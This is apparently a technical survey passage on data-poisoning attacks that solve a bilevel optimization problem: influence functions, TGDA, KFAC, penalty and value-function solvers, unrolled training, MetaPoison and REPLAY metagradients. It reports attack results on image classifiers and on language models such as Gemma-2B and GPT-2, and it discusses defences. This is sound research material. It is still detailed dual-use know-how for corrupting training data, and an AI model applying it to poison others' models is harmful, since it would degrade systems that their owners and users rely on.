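| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
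| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the result of retraining, and they suggest that the PBRF can replace retraining in many uses, including poisoning. That is reasonable for finding mislabelled examples but less convincing for an attacker whose victim trains from scratch, since the first column is then the relevant one. The test is harsh, though, because a random example barely affects a network, while poison is chosen for its effect. Basu and colleagues found that estimates were more accurate for the most influential points. However, Bae and colleagues found that the linear approximation deteriorated sharply as they removed more of the data, and an indiscriminate attacker typically adds several percent.

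An attacker who recomputes the hypergradient after each small change to the poison avoits most of the linearization error, because the derivative only has to be accurate near the current poison. Recomputing doesn't help if the Hessian is singular or if the victim's training reaches a different solution from the attacker's.

### Repairs and recent attacks

For models such as logistic regression, a correction that takes little compute recovers most of the Newton step's accuracy. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) divides each point's influence by $1-h$, where $h$ is the point's leverage, the share of the curvature along its direction that comes from the point itself. In the running example, removing $(1,-1)$ from the mixed data should return $w$ from 2/3 to 1, but the ordinary influence estimate of the new $w$ is 0.944. The poison supplies 1 of the 6 units of curvature,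 so $h=1/6$, and dividing the estimated change by $5/6$ gives exactly 1 for the new $w$.

Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points from five datasets of images, text and sound. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while rescaled ones estimated it closely. The rescaling matters for defenders who search for poison by its influence. When Rubinstein and Hopkins added one mislabelled image to the training data of a classifier of trucks and cars, the ordinary estimate understated the image's effect on the model. An attacker could exploit this by choosing points with high leverage.

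Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) revisited the linear solve for neural networks in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. They used an approximate inverse of the curvature matrix to reduce the number of steps the Neumann series needs. Solving the system more accurately significantly improved their estimates of which training data mattered, so solver error isn't always negligible.

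In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied Koh and Liang's perturbation formula to a network with no frozen layers, using the damped Gauss–Newton matrix. They trained a small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten passes. For each of 200 test images and ten target classes, they altered the 100 training images with the most useful influence and repeated only the last pass. The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 runs, and the share of runs in which the model predicted that class rose from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because one of the ten targets is always the class that the model already predicts. Of the other 1,800 runs, 547 succeeded, or about 30%.

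The effect generally shrank as Rosser and colleagues repeated more of the training, up to a full run from scratch. One would expect this from the PBRF, which describes a model that stays close to its starting point. On a language model with 8 million parameters, altering 100 stories shifted word probabilities in the intended direction but changed the top prediction at only 0.1% of the positions tested. Rosser and colleagues see no good evidence that such attacks would survive a full training run.

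Defenders have also used influence functions, with mixed results. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence scores to shortlist suspicious training examples for a text-summarization model, then checks the meaning of the top 20% more closely. But *Delta-Influence* reports that leading influence methods often fail to trace a poisoned model's behaviour back to the examples that caused it.

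## Approximate hypergradients for neural networks

Training a whole neural network violates the conditions behind the implicit formula. The attacker can still evaluate the formula at the current parameters, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* describes this as the usual practice. This gives a direction in which to change the poison, but no theorem guarantees that moving in that direction increases the damage.

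Flat directions, where the curvature is near zero, cause the most trouble. If the outer gradient along a direction is 1 and the curvature is $h$, solving $Hv=\nabla F$ gives $v=1/h$ in that direction, which is 100 for $h=0.01$ and −100 for $h=-0.01$. Networks have many flat directions, so a small error in $h$, such as the noise from estimating it on a small batch, can reverse the attacker's step. Adding damping of 0.1 to the curvature changes the two values to about 9 and 11, which agree in sign, but the attacker then underestimates how far poison could move the parameters along a flat direction.

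A cruder remedy replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which amounts to differentiating through a single training step. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, this overstates the first direction's contribution to the hypergradient by a factor of 100 relative to the second's.

### Total gradient descent ascent

In TGDA, the attack that Lu and colleagues built for neural networks, the learner takes ordinary gradient steps and the attacker follows the total derivative. A second network, the generator, produces the poison. If $\psi$ stands for the generator's parameters and $F$ for the loss on validation data, the two updates are

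$$w \leftarrow w - \beta\,\nabla_w L(D_c\cup D_p, w), \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \alpha\,\nabla_\psi\nabla_w L(D_c\cup D_p, w)\,H^{-1}\nabla F(w).$$

Conjugate gradient supplies the product $H^{-1}\nabla F$. By default, the learner takes 20 steps for each attacker step.

The one-parameter regression shows why the learner's steps matter. Suppose the learner starts from the clean model, $w=1$, the poison is $(1,-1)$, and the attacker measures damage on the clean training data. The outer gradient is zero at $w=1$, so it gives the attacker no direction in which to move the poison. After one learner step of size 0.1, $w$ is 0.8 and the total derivative with respect to the poison's feature is 0.43. After 20 steps, $w$ is almost exactly 2/3 and the derivative is 0.648, its correct value.

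Lu and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. With no learner steps, the attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 0.05 percentage points and that of a small neural network by 0.02. With one learner step, the drops were 2.38 and 1.01 points, and with 20 they were 2.79 and 1.50. Taking 20 attacker steps for each learner step produced slightly larger drops, 3.06 and 1.71 points, but needed ten times as much computation as the default.

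The generator takes a training image and its label and outputs an altered image, which keeps the label. Earlier attacks typically optimized poisoned points one at a time, but here the attacker optimizes the generator's weights instead of individual pixels, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of poisoned points. The MNIST experiments used 42,000 clean images for training and 18,000 for validation, so $\varepsilon = 3\%$ meant 1,260 poisoned images.

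Before the attack, Lu and colleagues trained the generator to reproduce its input. Without this step, the drops for logistic regression, the small network and a convolutional network shrank to 0.26, 0.57 and 0.41 points. They conclude that poison needs to resemble the clean data. A generator with random weights is also a poor starting point for a local search, which could explain the result equally well.

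The table gives the main results at $\varepsilon = 3\%$, all measured after retraining the victim from scratch on the mixed data. The MNIST baseline is the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 baseline is Lu and colleagues' adaptation of MetaPoison, a targeted attack that differentiates through two training steps and averages over 24 models.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Drop from TGDA | Hours | Drop from rival | Hours |
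|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 1.1 | 2.53 | 27 |
| MNIST, small network | 98.04% | 1.50 | 15 | 0.37 | 239 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 75 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 4.29 | 42 | 1.13 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 162 | 2.05 | 108 |

The error rate more than doubled for both the convolutional network on MNIST (from 0.87% to 1.98%) and ResNet-18 (from 5.05% to 10.59%). Still, Lu and colleagues had hoped for accuracy drops far larger than the poisoning fraction, which seem possible in simpler settings. Computation also limited the attacks. The CIFAR-10 attacks ran on eight GPUs, and for ResNet-18 Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and attacked each separately.

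TGDA also failed to find stronger attacks on the simplest model, logistic regression. Poison designed against the MNIST convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 from poison designed against logistic regression itself. Both attacks used the same generator architecture, so the direct attack was weaker than that architecture allowed, even though the victim's training problem was convex. Poison designed against logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the two networks by only 0.12 and 0.27 points.

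Sever was the most effective defence tested. It removes points whose gradients look like outliers, and in this case it removed 3% of the training data. Between 76% and 88% of the accuracy drop remained, though Lu and colleagues call the reduction in damage significant.

### Warm starts and retraining

Lu and colleagues retrained every victim from scratch, so the damage in the table can't be left over from earlier versions of the poison. Their warm start produced slightly stronger poison than their cold start, but the cold start reset the classifier to its clean pretrained weights rather than random ones. In the regression example, the attacker's gradient vanishes at the clean model, so resetting to it is an unfavourable version of a cold start. The comparison therefore doesn't show how an attack would fare if it retrained from random weights each time.

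*Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) gives a theory of cold starts for training that repeatedly applies a map which multiplies the distance between any two parameter vectors by at most some $q<1$. A gradient descent step is such a map if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex and the step size is small enough. In the regression example with a step size of 0.1, $q$ is 0.4.

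Their method starts training from the same point for every attacker step, but uses more training steps and larger batches as the attack goes on. They prove that the average squared size of the hypergradient falls below $\delta^2$ after on the order of $1/\delta^4$ sampled evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the poison has constraints, the result applies to a projected version of the hypergradient. This is the best possible order under their assumptions, and researchers had thought a warm start was essential for reaching it.

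The bound also grows with the 16th power of $1/(1-q)$. For $q=0.9$ that factor is $10^{16}$, so the theorem describes how computation scales with accuracy but is almost useless for predicting running times. In a data-poisoning experiment, Grazzi and colleagues found that a warm start could help, although their method remained competitive.

### A cheaper inverse

Conjugate gradient must solve a new linear system at every attacker step. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) instead builds an approximate curvature matrix that is easy to invert. It starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix and ignores interactions between layers.

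In a layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix, each training example contributes a Kronecker product to the curvature, which is the matrix of all products between the entries of two smaller matrices. One of these is $aa^\top$, and the other describes the curvature with respect to the layer's output. KFAC averages each factor separately over the examples, giving $A$ for the inputs and $B$ for the outputs, and approximates the layer's curvature by $B\otimes A$. This introduces an error when the two factors are correlated. If both factors are 1 for one example and 3 for another, the average of their products is 5, but the product of their averages is 4.

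The gain is a simple inverse. If $V$ is the part of the outer gradient that belongs to the layer, arranged in the shape of its weight matrix, then

$$(B\otimes A)^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}(V) = \mathrm{vec}\big(B^{-1}VA^{-1}\big),$$

where vec writes a matrix as one long vector. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a curvature matrix with $10^{12}$ entries, but $A$ and $B$ have only two million entries between them. Both still need damping before inversion.

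*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* measured the accuracy of the inverse on linear regression with 100 examples. KFAC's relative error was 0.8% with 10, 100 or 500 parameters. Ten steps of conjugate gradient had errors of 0.06%, 0.09% and 7.8% respectively. The error grew because the problem becomes ill-conditioned as the number of parameters increases. The test favours KFAC because its approximation is exact for linear regression, apart from sampling noise, but isn't guaranteed to be exact for nonlinear networks.

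### Training as a penalty

Other solvers replace the training problem with a term in the attacker's objective. Mehra and Hamm penalize the size of the training gradient. For an indiscriminate attack, their method minimizes

$$-L(D_e, w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_w L(D_c\cup D_p, w)\big\|^2$$

over both the poison and the parameters. It takes several gradient steps on $w$ for each step on the poison, and raises $\gamma$ by 10% whenever the gradients of this objective become small enough.

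The method recovers the hypergradient without inverting a matrix. When $w$ minimizes the objective for a fixed poison, $\nabla F = \gamma H r$, where $r$ is the training gradient. Hence $r = H^{-1}\nabla F/\gamma$, so the training gradient is a scaled version of the product that conjugate gradient would otherwise compute. Differentiating the penalty with respect to the poison multiplies $r$ by $\gamma$, which cancels the $1/\gamma$ and gives minus the implicit formula evaluated at $w$.

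This $w$ differs from the trained model unless $\gamma$ is very large. In the regression example with the poison $(1,-1)$, $\gamma=1$ gives $w=0.613$ and a derivative of 0.718, while $\gamma=10$ gives $w=0.662$ and a derivative of 0.655. The correct values are 0.667 and 0.648. If $\gamma$ is below 5/36, the damage term outweighs the penalty and the objective has no minimum.

Mehra and Hamm prove that, if the constraint gradients are linearly independent at the limit, any limit point as $\gamma$ goes to infinity and the tolerance goes to zero satisfies the KKT conditions of the problem that constrains the training gradient to be zero. For a network, such a point could be a saddle point or a maximum of the training loss. They therefore add a small multiple of the training loss to the objective for $w$ and reduce it over time. When training has several solutions, their method targets the optimistic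 version of the problem.

The penalty method still uses second derivatives, because each step on $w$ multiplies the Hessian by the training gradient. Value-function methods avoid them entirely. They require the training loss at $w$ to be as low as the lowest training loss for the same poison:

$$\max_{D_p,\,w}\; L(D_e, w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(D_c\cup D_p, w) - \min_{w'} L(D_c\cup D_p, w') \le 0.$$

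BOME, short for "bilevel optimization made easy", belongs to this family. In practice, a few training steps on a second copy of the model approximate the exact minimum over $w'$.

Suppose the attacker puts the constraint into the objective with a weight $\gamma$. To find how the penalty changes with a poisoned point $z$, the attacker needs only first derivatives:

$$\gamma\,\big[\nabla_z \ell(w;z) - \nabla_z \ell(w';z)\big].$$

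As in the zero-sum game, the response of $w'$ drops out because the training loss is flat at its minimum. In the regression example, the hypergradient estimate is 0.698 for $\gamma=10$ and 0.653 for $\gamma=100$. But the estimate is a large multiple of a small difference, so a large $\gamma$ requires training $w'$ accurately. At $\gamma=100$, an error of 0.001 in $w'$ shifts the estimate by about 0.23.

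### Comparisons on poisoning

Mehra and Hamm compared solvers on logistic regression with 1,000 clean MNIST training images. The poisoned images had wrong labels and could be changed without limit. The clean model was 87% accurate. At $\varepsilon = 3\%$, accuracy fell to 74.4% with an approximate linear solve and to 75.1% with the penalty method. This difference was smaller than the variation between runs, but the penalty method was faster. Randomly mislabelled images lowered accuracy only to 85.2%, and Mehra and Hamm quote a figure of 82% from Muñoz-González and colleagues.

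These drops of about 12 points are more than four times the drop TGDA caused on logistic regression at the same $\varepsilon$, but the settings differ too much to attribute the difference to the solver. Lu and colleagues used 42 times as many clean images and kept the original labels. They also showed, for two older attacks, that a fixed poisoning fraction does less damage as the training set grows.

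*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* offers a closer comparison, with every attack at $\varepsilon = 3\%$ and a victim retrained on the result. The entries are accuracy drops in percentage points, with the attack's running time in brackets:

| Data and model | TGDA | TGDA with KFAC | BOME | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) | 1.52 |
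| MNIST, small network | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) | 0.17 |

KFAC did the most damage in each case, in about the same time as BOME, though the reason is less clear. On logistic regression, conjugate gradient run to convergence would give the exact inverse that KFAC only approximates. Either conjugate gradient stopped well short of convergence, or KFAC's inexact directions happened to lead to a better local maximum. The CIFAR-10 row has a weak baseline. Lu and colleagues reported a drop of 4.29 points for TGDA on a convolutional network, more than the 3.44 with KFAC here, although their clean model was more accurate (69.4% against 64.3%).

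In the KFAC paper's experiments on learning to down-weight mislabelled examples for the language model BERT, KFAC needed less memory than conjugate gradient or the Neumann series, and slightly more than a method that ignores curvature. The paper doesn't report memory use for poisoning.

The solvers ranked similarly when the attacker could perturb every CIFAR-10 training image. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 42.3% with KFAC, 48.1% with BOME and 78.2% with conjugate gradient. But a simpler method, error-minimizing noise, lowered it to 32.7% in under half an hour, while KFAC took 3.8 hours. It chooses perturbations that make the training loss small, so that the network learns to associate the noise with the labels.

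That shortcut fails when the attacker can only add training examples. In Lu and colleagues' tests at $\varepsilon = 3\%$, error-minimizing noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.19 percentage points, compared with 5.54 for TGDA. A bilevel solver's extra computation is therefore easier to justify when most of the training data stay clean.

The solvers also differ in what they require and what theory supports them:

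| Solver | Main cost per attacker step | Extra memory | Assumptions | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA | One Hessian-vector product per conjugate-gradient step | A few vectors the size of the model | Finished training, positive curvature | No guarantee for networks |
| KFAC | Two small matrix inversions per layer | Two matrices per layer | As for TGDA, plus KFAC's approximations | No guarantee for the attack |
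| Penalty method | One Hessian-vector product per training step | A few vectors the size of the model | Unique training solution, invertible Hessian | Limit points satisfy KKT conditions |
| Value function | Ordinary training steps on two models | A second copy of the model | Second copy reaches the lowest training loss | Exact constraint gives the optimistic bilevel problem |
| Grazzi and colleagues | A growing number of training and linear-solver steps | A few vectors the size of the model | Training map is a contraction | Small average hypergradient at a known rate |

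## Differentiating through the training run

The implicit formula assumes that training has finished. Unrolling instead treats training as a finite sequence of updates and applies the chain rule to them. This gives the exact derivative of the model the updates produce, even if training stops early or the Hessian is singular. It also makes the optimistic and pessimistic conventions unnecessary, because the updates lead to one particular model.

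### The backward recursion

Let $s_t$ be everything the learner carries from one training step to the next. This includes the parameters and, for some optimizers, running averages of past gradients. With $z$ for the poisoned data, each step has the form

$$s_{t+1} = h(s_t, z), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1,$$

and the attacker judges the final state by the outer objective $F(s_T)$. Write $a_t$ for the derivative of $F$ with respect to $s_t$. A small change in $s_t$ affects the final model only through $s_{t+1}$, so

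$$a_T = \nabla F(s_T), \qquad a_t = a_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(s_t, z).$$

The poison can influence every step, and its total derivative adds up those influences:

$$\frac{dF}{dz} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}(s_t, z).$$

This is reverse-mode differentiation, which starts at the last training step and works back to the first. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel of every poisoned image. The attacker could also work forward from the first step, but would then have to carry a separate derivative for each pixel. For gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the two factors are

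$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial w} = I - \eta H(w_t), \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial z} = -\eta\,\nabla_z\nabla_w \ell(w_t; z),$$

so the backward pass needs only products with the Hessian and never its inverse.

In the one-parameter regression, take the poison $(1, y)$, a starting value of $w=0$ and a step size of 0.1. The update is $w_{t+1} = 0.4\,w_t + 0.1(5+y)$. Each step adds 0.1 to the derivative with respect to the label and multiplies the contribution of earlier steps by 0.4. After $T$ steps,

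$$\frac{dw_T}{dy} = 0.1\,(1 + 0.4 + \dots + 0.4^{T-1}) = \frac{1-0.4^T}{6}.$$

This is 0.100 after one step and 0.156 after three, and approaches the implicit formula's value of 0.167. The backward pass gives the same result by starting from the last step. With $y=-1$, three steps lead to $w=0.624$, where the clean loss has slope $a_3=-1.88$. Multiplying by 0.4 at each step back gives $a_2=-0.752$ and $a_1=-0.301$. The slope of the clean loss in $y$ is 0.1 times the sum of the three, or $-0.293$.

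### What a short unroll leaves out

An attacker who can't afford to differentiate the whole run can shorten it in two ways. One is to train for only $T$ steps and differentiate all of them. The other is to train to the end but differentiate only the last $T$ steps. The table gives the resulting slope of the clean loss with respect to the poison's feature, at the poison $(1,-1)$:

| $T$ | Train for $T$ steps only | Finish training, differentiate the last $T$ steps |
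|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.389 |
| 3 | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.648 |

The correct slope for a fully trained victim is 0.648. The first method has the larger error because it also evaluates the derivatives at parameters still far from their final values. Truncation causes bias only when the victim trains for more steps than the calculation includes, so 0.564 would be exact if the victim stopped after three steps.

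Once training has converged, differentiating the last $T$ steps is the same calculation as truncating the Neumann series after $T$ terms, so it also underestimates the response in flat directions. With a step size of 0.1, capturing half of the response in a direction with curvature 0.06 takes 115 steps.

This bias can harm results in practice. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learned how much weight to give each training example for reward models, which score chatbots' answers. They divided the training run into segments and differentiated through one segment at a time. This worked with 10 or 20 segments, but performance fell significantly when each segment contained only a few steps. They suggest that this may partly explain earlier negative results with short unrolls.

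### Running the updates in reverse

The backward pass needs every intermediate state. For a network with a million parameters and 10,000 training steps, saving the parameters alone at every step would take 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided storing all these states by using back-gradient optimization, a method from work on hyperparameter tuning. Their attack trains for a fixed number of steps, keeps only the final parameters, and recomputes the earlier ones during the backward pass by undoing the updates.

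Undoing a gradient step exactly requires the gradient at the earlier parameters, which are the unknowns. The published algorithm uses the gradient at the later parameters instead:

$$w_{t-1} \approx w_t + \eta\,\nabla_w L(w_t).$$

In the regression example, training moves $w$ from 0 through 0.4 and 0.56 to 0.624. Reversing the updates gives 0.598, 0.557 and 0.492 instead of 0.56, 0.4 and 0, so the error grows with each reversed step. As a result, the algorithm computes the derivative of $w$ with respect to the feature as $-0.347$, while the exact value for three steps is $-0.300$. Smaller training steps would reduce the error.

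Muñoz-González and colleagues list gradient descent with a fixed step size as reversible. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) disagree, writing in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that stochastic gradient descent without momentum isn't reversible. The regression example supports this claim. With a step size of 1/6, every starting value reaches 2/3 in one step, so the starting value can't be recovered from the final parameter. Momentum helps because the optimizer's state records the latest move, but rounding errors still cause problems when the steps are reversed.

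In the original experiments, back-gradient optimization worked well on small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues optimized one poisoned point at a time, starting from a copy of a training example with its label changed and then keeping that label fixed. For spam and ransomware detection, they used 100 training examples and unrolled 80 to 200 steps. On Spambase, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and the error of a network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. On MNIST, poisoned points making up less than 6% of the data nearly doubled the error of a logistic regression trained on 1,000 images.

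The attack could also target a specific kind of mistake. To make the classifier classify eights as threes, the attacker relabelled the eights in the validation set as threes and minimized the loss on them. Less than 4% poison raised the error rate on eights from about 20% to 50% and hardly affected the other digits.

Ten poisoned points among 1,000 training images slightly raised the error of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, but not significantly. The same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks may be more resilient, but acknowledged that they had tested only a very small fraction of poisoned points. The weakness of back-gradient optimization also appears to be part of the explanation, since the later TGDA attack did about twelve times as much damage to a convolutional network on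 MNIST.

Unrolling is still used for smaller models. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes an attack that, at each step, initializes a new regression model, differentiates through its training, and changes both the features and the responses of the poisoned points.

### Short unrolls over many models

A more accurate derivative doesn't help if it is computed for the wrong model, and the attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting parameters or the order of its data. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) found that poison designed on a single network overfits to that network's current parameters and fails on a newly initialized one. The attack therefore uses 24 surrogate networks, each at a different stage of training. For every attacker step, it takes two training steps on a copy of each network with the poison included, differentiates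 through those two steps, and averages the results. The networks then train on clean data for another epoch (one pass through the data) and restart from new random parameters when they reach the end of their schedule. This optimizes each poisoned image to have a small effect at any stage of training. After two steps with the poison, the surrogate networks on average still classify the target correctly, but the small effects accumulate over the victim's training.

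MetaPoison is mainly a targeted attack. It made networks trained from scratch give a chosen test image the attacker's label in 40–90% of attempts, depending on the network and the classes, using barely visible changes to 1% of CIFAR-10 and correctly labelled images. Poison designed on a single network was ineffective, and success levelled off at about 24 networks. Restarting the networks raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Unrolling two to nine steps worked about equally well, while one step was clearly worse and twelve slightly better.

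Huang and colleagues give two further reasons for keeping the unroll short: numerical errors grow with every step, and truncation error shrinks exponentially as steps are added. The second reason is weak for flat directions, where the error can shrink very slowly. Their indiscriminate version raised overall error by only a few percentage points. They attribute the small effect to the number of images the poison has to affect at once, but the missing long-run response could also have contributed.

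### Storing a few states and replaying the rest

Engstrom and colleagues found a way to differentiate through the full run without storing or reversing it. They use the term metagradient for the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to any choice made before training, including the data. Training is repeatable if the learner fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so their algorithm, REPLAY, can recover any state by restarting from an earlier saved state.

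Suppose training takes 1,000 steps and REPLAY divides each segment of training into $k=10$ parts. The first run saves only every hundredth state. To reach the end of training, REPLAY restarts from state 900 and saves every tenth state, then restarts from state 990 and saves all ten that follow. It differentiates backward through those ten, deletes them, and restarts from state 980. The saved states form a tree in which every node has $k$ branches, and REPLAY visits the leaves from last to first.

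The tree has about $\log_k T$ levels and holds at most $k$ states on each, so storage is of order $k\log_k T$. Each level requires replaying roughly one full training run, for a total of about $1+\log_k T$ runs. In the example, this means storing 30 states instead of 1,000 but computing about four training runs instead of one. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, the parameters in those states would take 120 gigabytes instead of four terabytes.

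Besides the replays, the method has to differentiate through the backward pass in each training step, which takes two to three times as many operations as the pass itself. The implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic and can't use some of the specialized software that speeds up ordinary training. Even so, Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters.

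### When the exact derivative is useless

For standard training routines, the metagradients that REPLAY computed were often infinite and generally didn't help with optimization. This is because the backward recursion multiplies by $I-\eta H$ at each step. This factor shrinks the contribution of earlier steps where the curvature is positive and the step size small, but where the curvature is negative it is larger than 1 and makes the contribution grow.

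The model from the discussion of games, which predicts $w^2$ for one kind of input and $w$ for another, provides a small example. Its training loss is $\tfrac12(w^2-1)^2 + \tfrac12(w-y)^2$, where the attacker controls the response $y$. Suppose the learner starts at $w=0$ with a step size of 0.1. The curvature there is $-1$, so the factor is 1.1. At $y=0$ the learner never moves, and after 100 steps the derivative of $w$ with respect to $y$ is $1.1^{100}-1$, or about 13,800. The derivative is exact, but linear extrapolation from it would put $w$ at about 138 when $y$ is raised to 0.01. Training with $y=0.01$ actually ends near $w=0.71$, where the derivative is about 0.5.

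A derivative is useful for choosing a step only if it stays roughly the same over the length of that step. Engstrom and colleagues measure this property, which they call metasmoothness, by training three times. Let $f(z)$ be the outer loss after training on data $z$, let $v$ be a direction in which to change the data, and let $h$ be a small number. Then

$$\Delta(z) = \frac{f(z+hv)-f(z)}{h}, \qquad S = \left|\frac{\Delta(z+hv)-\Delta(z)}{h}\right|.$$

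A small $S$ means the slope barely changes from one interval to the next. In the example, measuring $w$ itself from $y=0$ with $h=0.01$ gives a slope of 71 and then 0.5, so $S$ is about 7,000.

To compare training routines, they use a simpler score based on the parameters of the three trained models. For each parameter, they check whether the second change in the data moves it in the same direction as the first. They average the agreement over all parameters, giving more weight to those that moved further. The score runs from $-1$ to 1, where 1 means complete agreement. It detects reversals but not jumps, so the example above would score 1 because $w$ rises both times. For versions of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, the score still strongly predicted how much metagradient steps could raise the validation loss.

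Most of the changes that made training smoother were ordinary design choices, such as widening layers, scaling down the network's final output, and placing batch normalization (which rescales the values inside a network) before the activation function instead of after it. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

### Poisoning CIFAR-10 with metagradients

Metagradient descent repeatedly computes a metagradient and takes a step along it. For the poisoning attack, Engstrom and colleagues trained a smooth ResNet-9 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and let the attacker alter 1,000 of them. They give the budget as 2.5% of the whole training set. As a fraction of the 39,000 clean images, $\varepsilon$ is 2.6%.

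The poisoned images start as unaltered training images. For each attacker step, a new model trains from random parameters on a reshuffled dataset that contains the current poison. REPLAY then differentiates the loss on a batch of validation images through the whole run. The attacker moves every poisoned value by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its derivative and clips pixels to the valid range. Using new starting parameters for each run prevents the poison from adapting to a single network. MetaPoison achieves the same thing with its ensemble.

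Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. A single-layer network reaches 83% on the clean data, so the poison removed more accuracy than the extra layers had added. Under the same limits on pixel values, the previous best attack, Gradient Canceling, lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The attacker doesn't choose how the victim trains, so the result for a smooth routine could overstate the threat. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tested the same poison on the corresponding ordinary routine, which lacks the changes that make training smooth. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack kept about 70% of its effect, which suggests that an attacker can use a smooth model as a surrogate for a less smooth victim.

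This drop of 10.2 points is nearly twice the 5.54 that TGDA achieved on ResNet-18 at a similar budget, but the two attacks differ in more than the derivative. Metagradient descent optimized the labels as well as the images, while TGDA left the labels unchanged. Metagradient descent also replaced clean images instead of adding to them, though losing 1,000 of 40,000 images should matter little. Label control alone doesn't explain the damage, because simple label flipping in the KFAC experiments lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only 0.17 points at $\varepsilon=3\%$. Engstrom and colleagues did not test the poison against data sanitization or on other architectures, and they placed no limit on how strange the images could look.

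### Longer runs and language models

In a follow-up, *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested how well metagradients predict the results of retraining. They used REPLAY to estimate how a model's loss would change if the learner left out a random 1% of the training data. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.96 with actual retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than chance. The tests kept the starting parameters and data order fixed, so they measure the quality of the derivative but not whether its predictions hold for runs where these differ.

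Each of these predictions needs a metagradient for one test example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) considers the full matrix of influences, which has an entry for each pair of training and test examples. An indiscriminate attacker doesn't need this matrix, because the average validation loss is a single number and one backward pass computes its gradient with respect to all the poison.

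*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models learning arithmetic from scratch, and it failed. For a model with 86 million parameters, the metagradient grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step of the backward pass. Over 30,518 training steps, growth of 0.45% compounds to a factor of about $10^{59}$, while the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about $10^{38}$. Almost 45% of the scores were not finite. Clipping the metagradient kept the scores finite but not useful, since their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22 and could easily have been due to chance. Stronger damping in the optimizer stopped the model from learning arithmetic at all.

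Shorter stretches worked much better. On a model with 152 million parameters, differentiating through 100 steps from a saved checkpoint gave correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. A method that used gradients at a single checkpoint, without unrolling, gave correlations close to zero on the same tests. On the smaller model, the correlation vanished when Lee and colleagues extended the stretch to 400 steps. They also used smaller batches, so the length may not be the only cause. Useful unrolls can therefore be much longer than MetaPoison's two steps, though still much shorter than a full training run.

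Even the accurate scores were specific to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the rankings of individual training blocks correlated with the originals at 0.09 or less. Broader patterns, such as which type of training text contained the most influential blocks, carried over. An attacker who relied on a single run could choose examples that matter only in that run, which is another reason to average over several.

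Fine-tuning is easier for the attacker in this respect, because the victim may start from published weights. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write text that changes another in a chosen way. An attacker can't change text by small amounts, as they can with pixels, so the researchers computed the metagradient with respect to the weight of each training document and used it as a reward for the model that wrote the document. In one test, they tried to imprint a 6-by-7-pixel pattern on the signs of the changes to GPT-2's output weights. The generator was prompted only to paraphrase Wikipedia articles.

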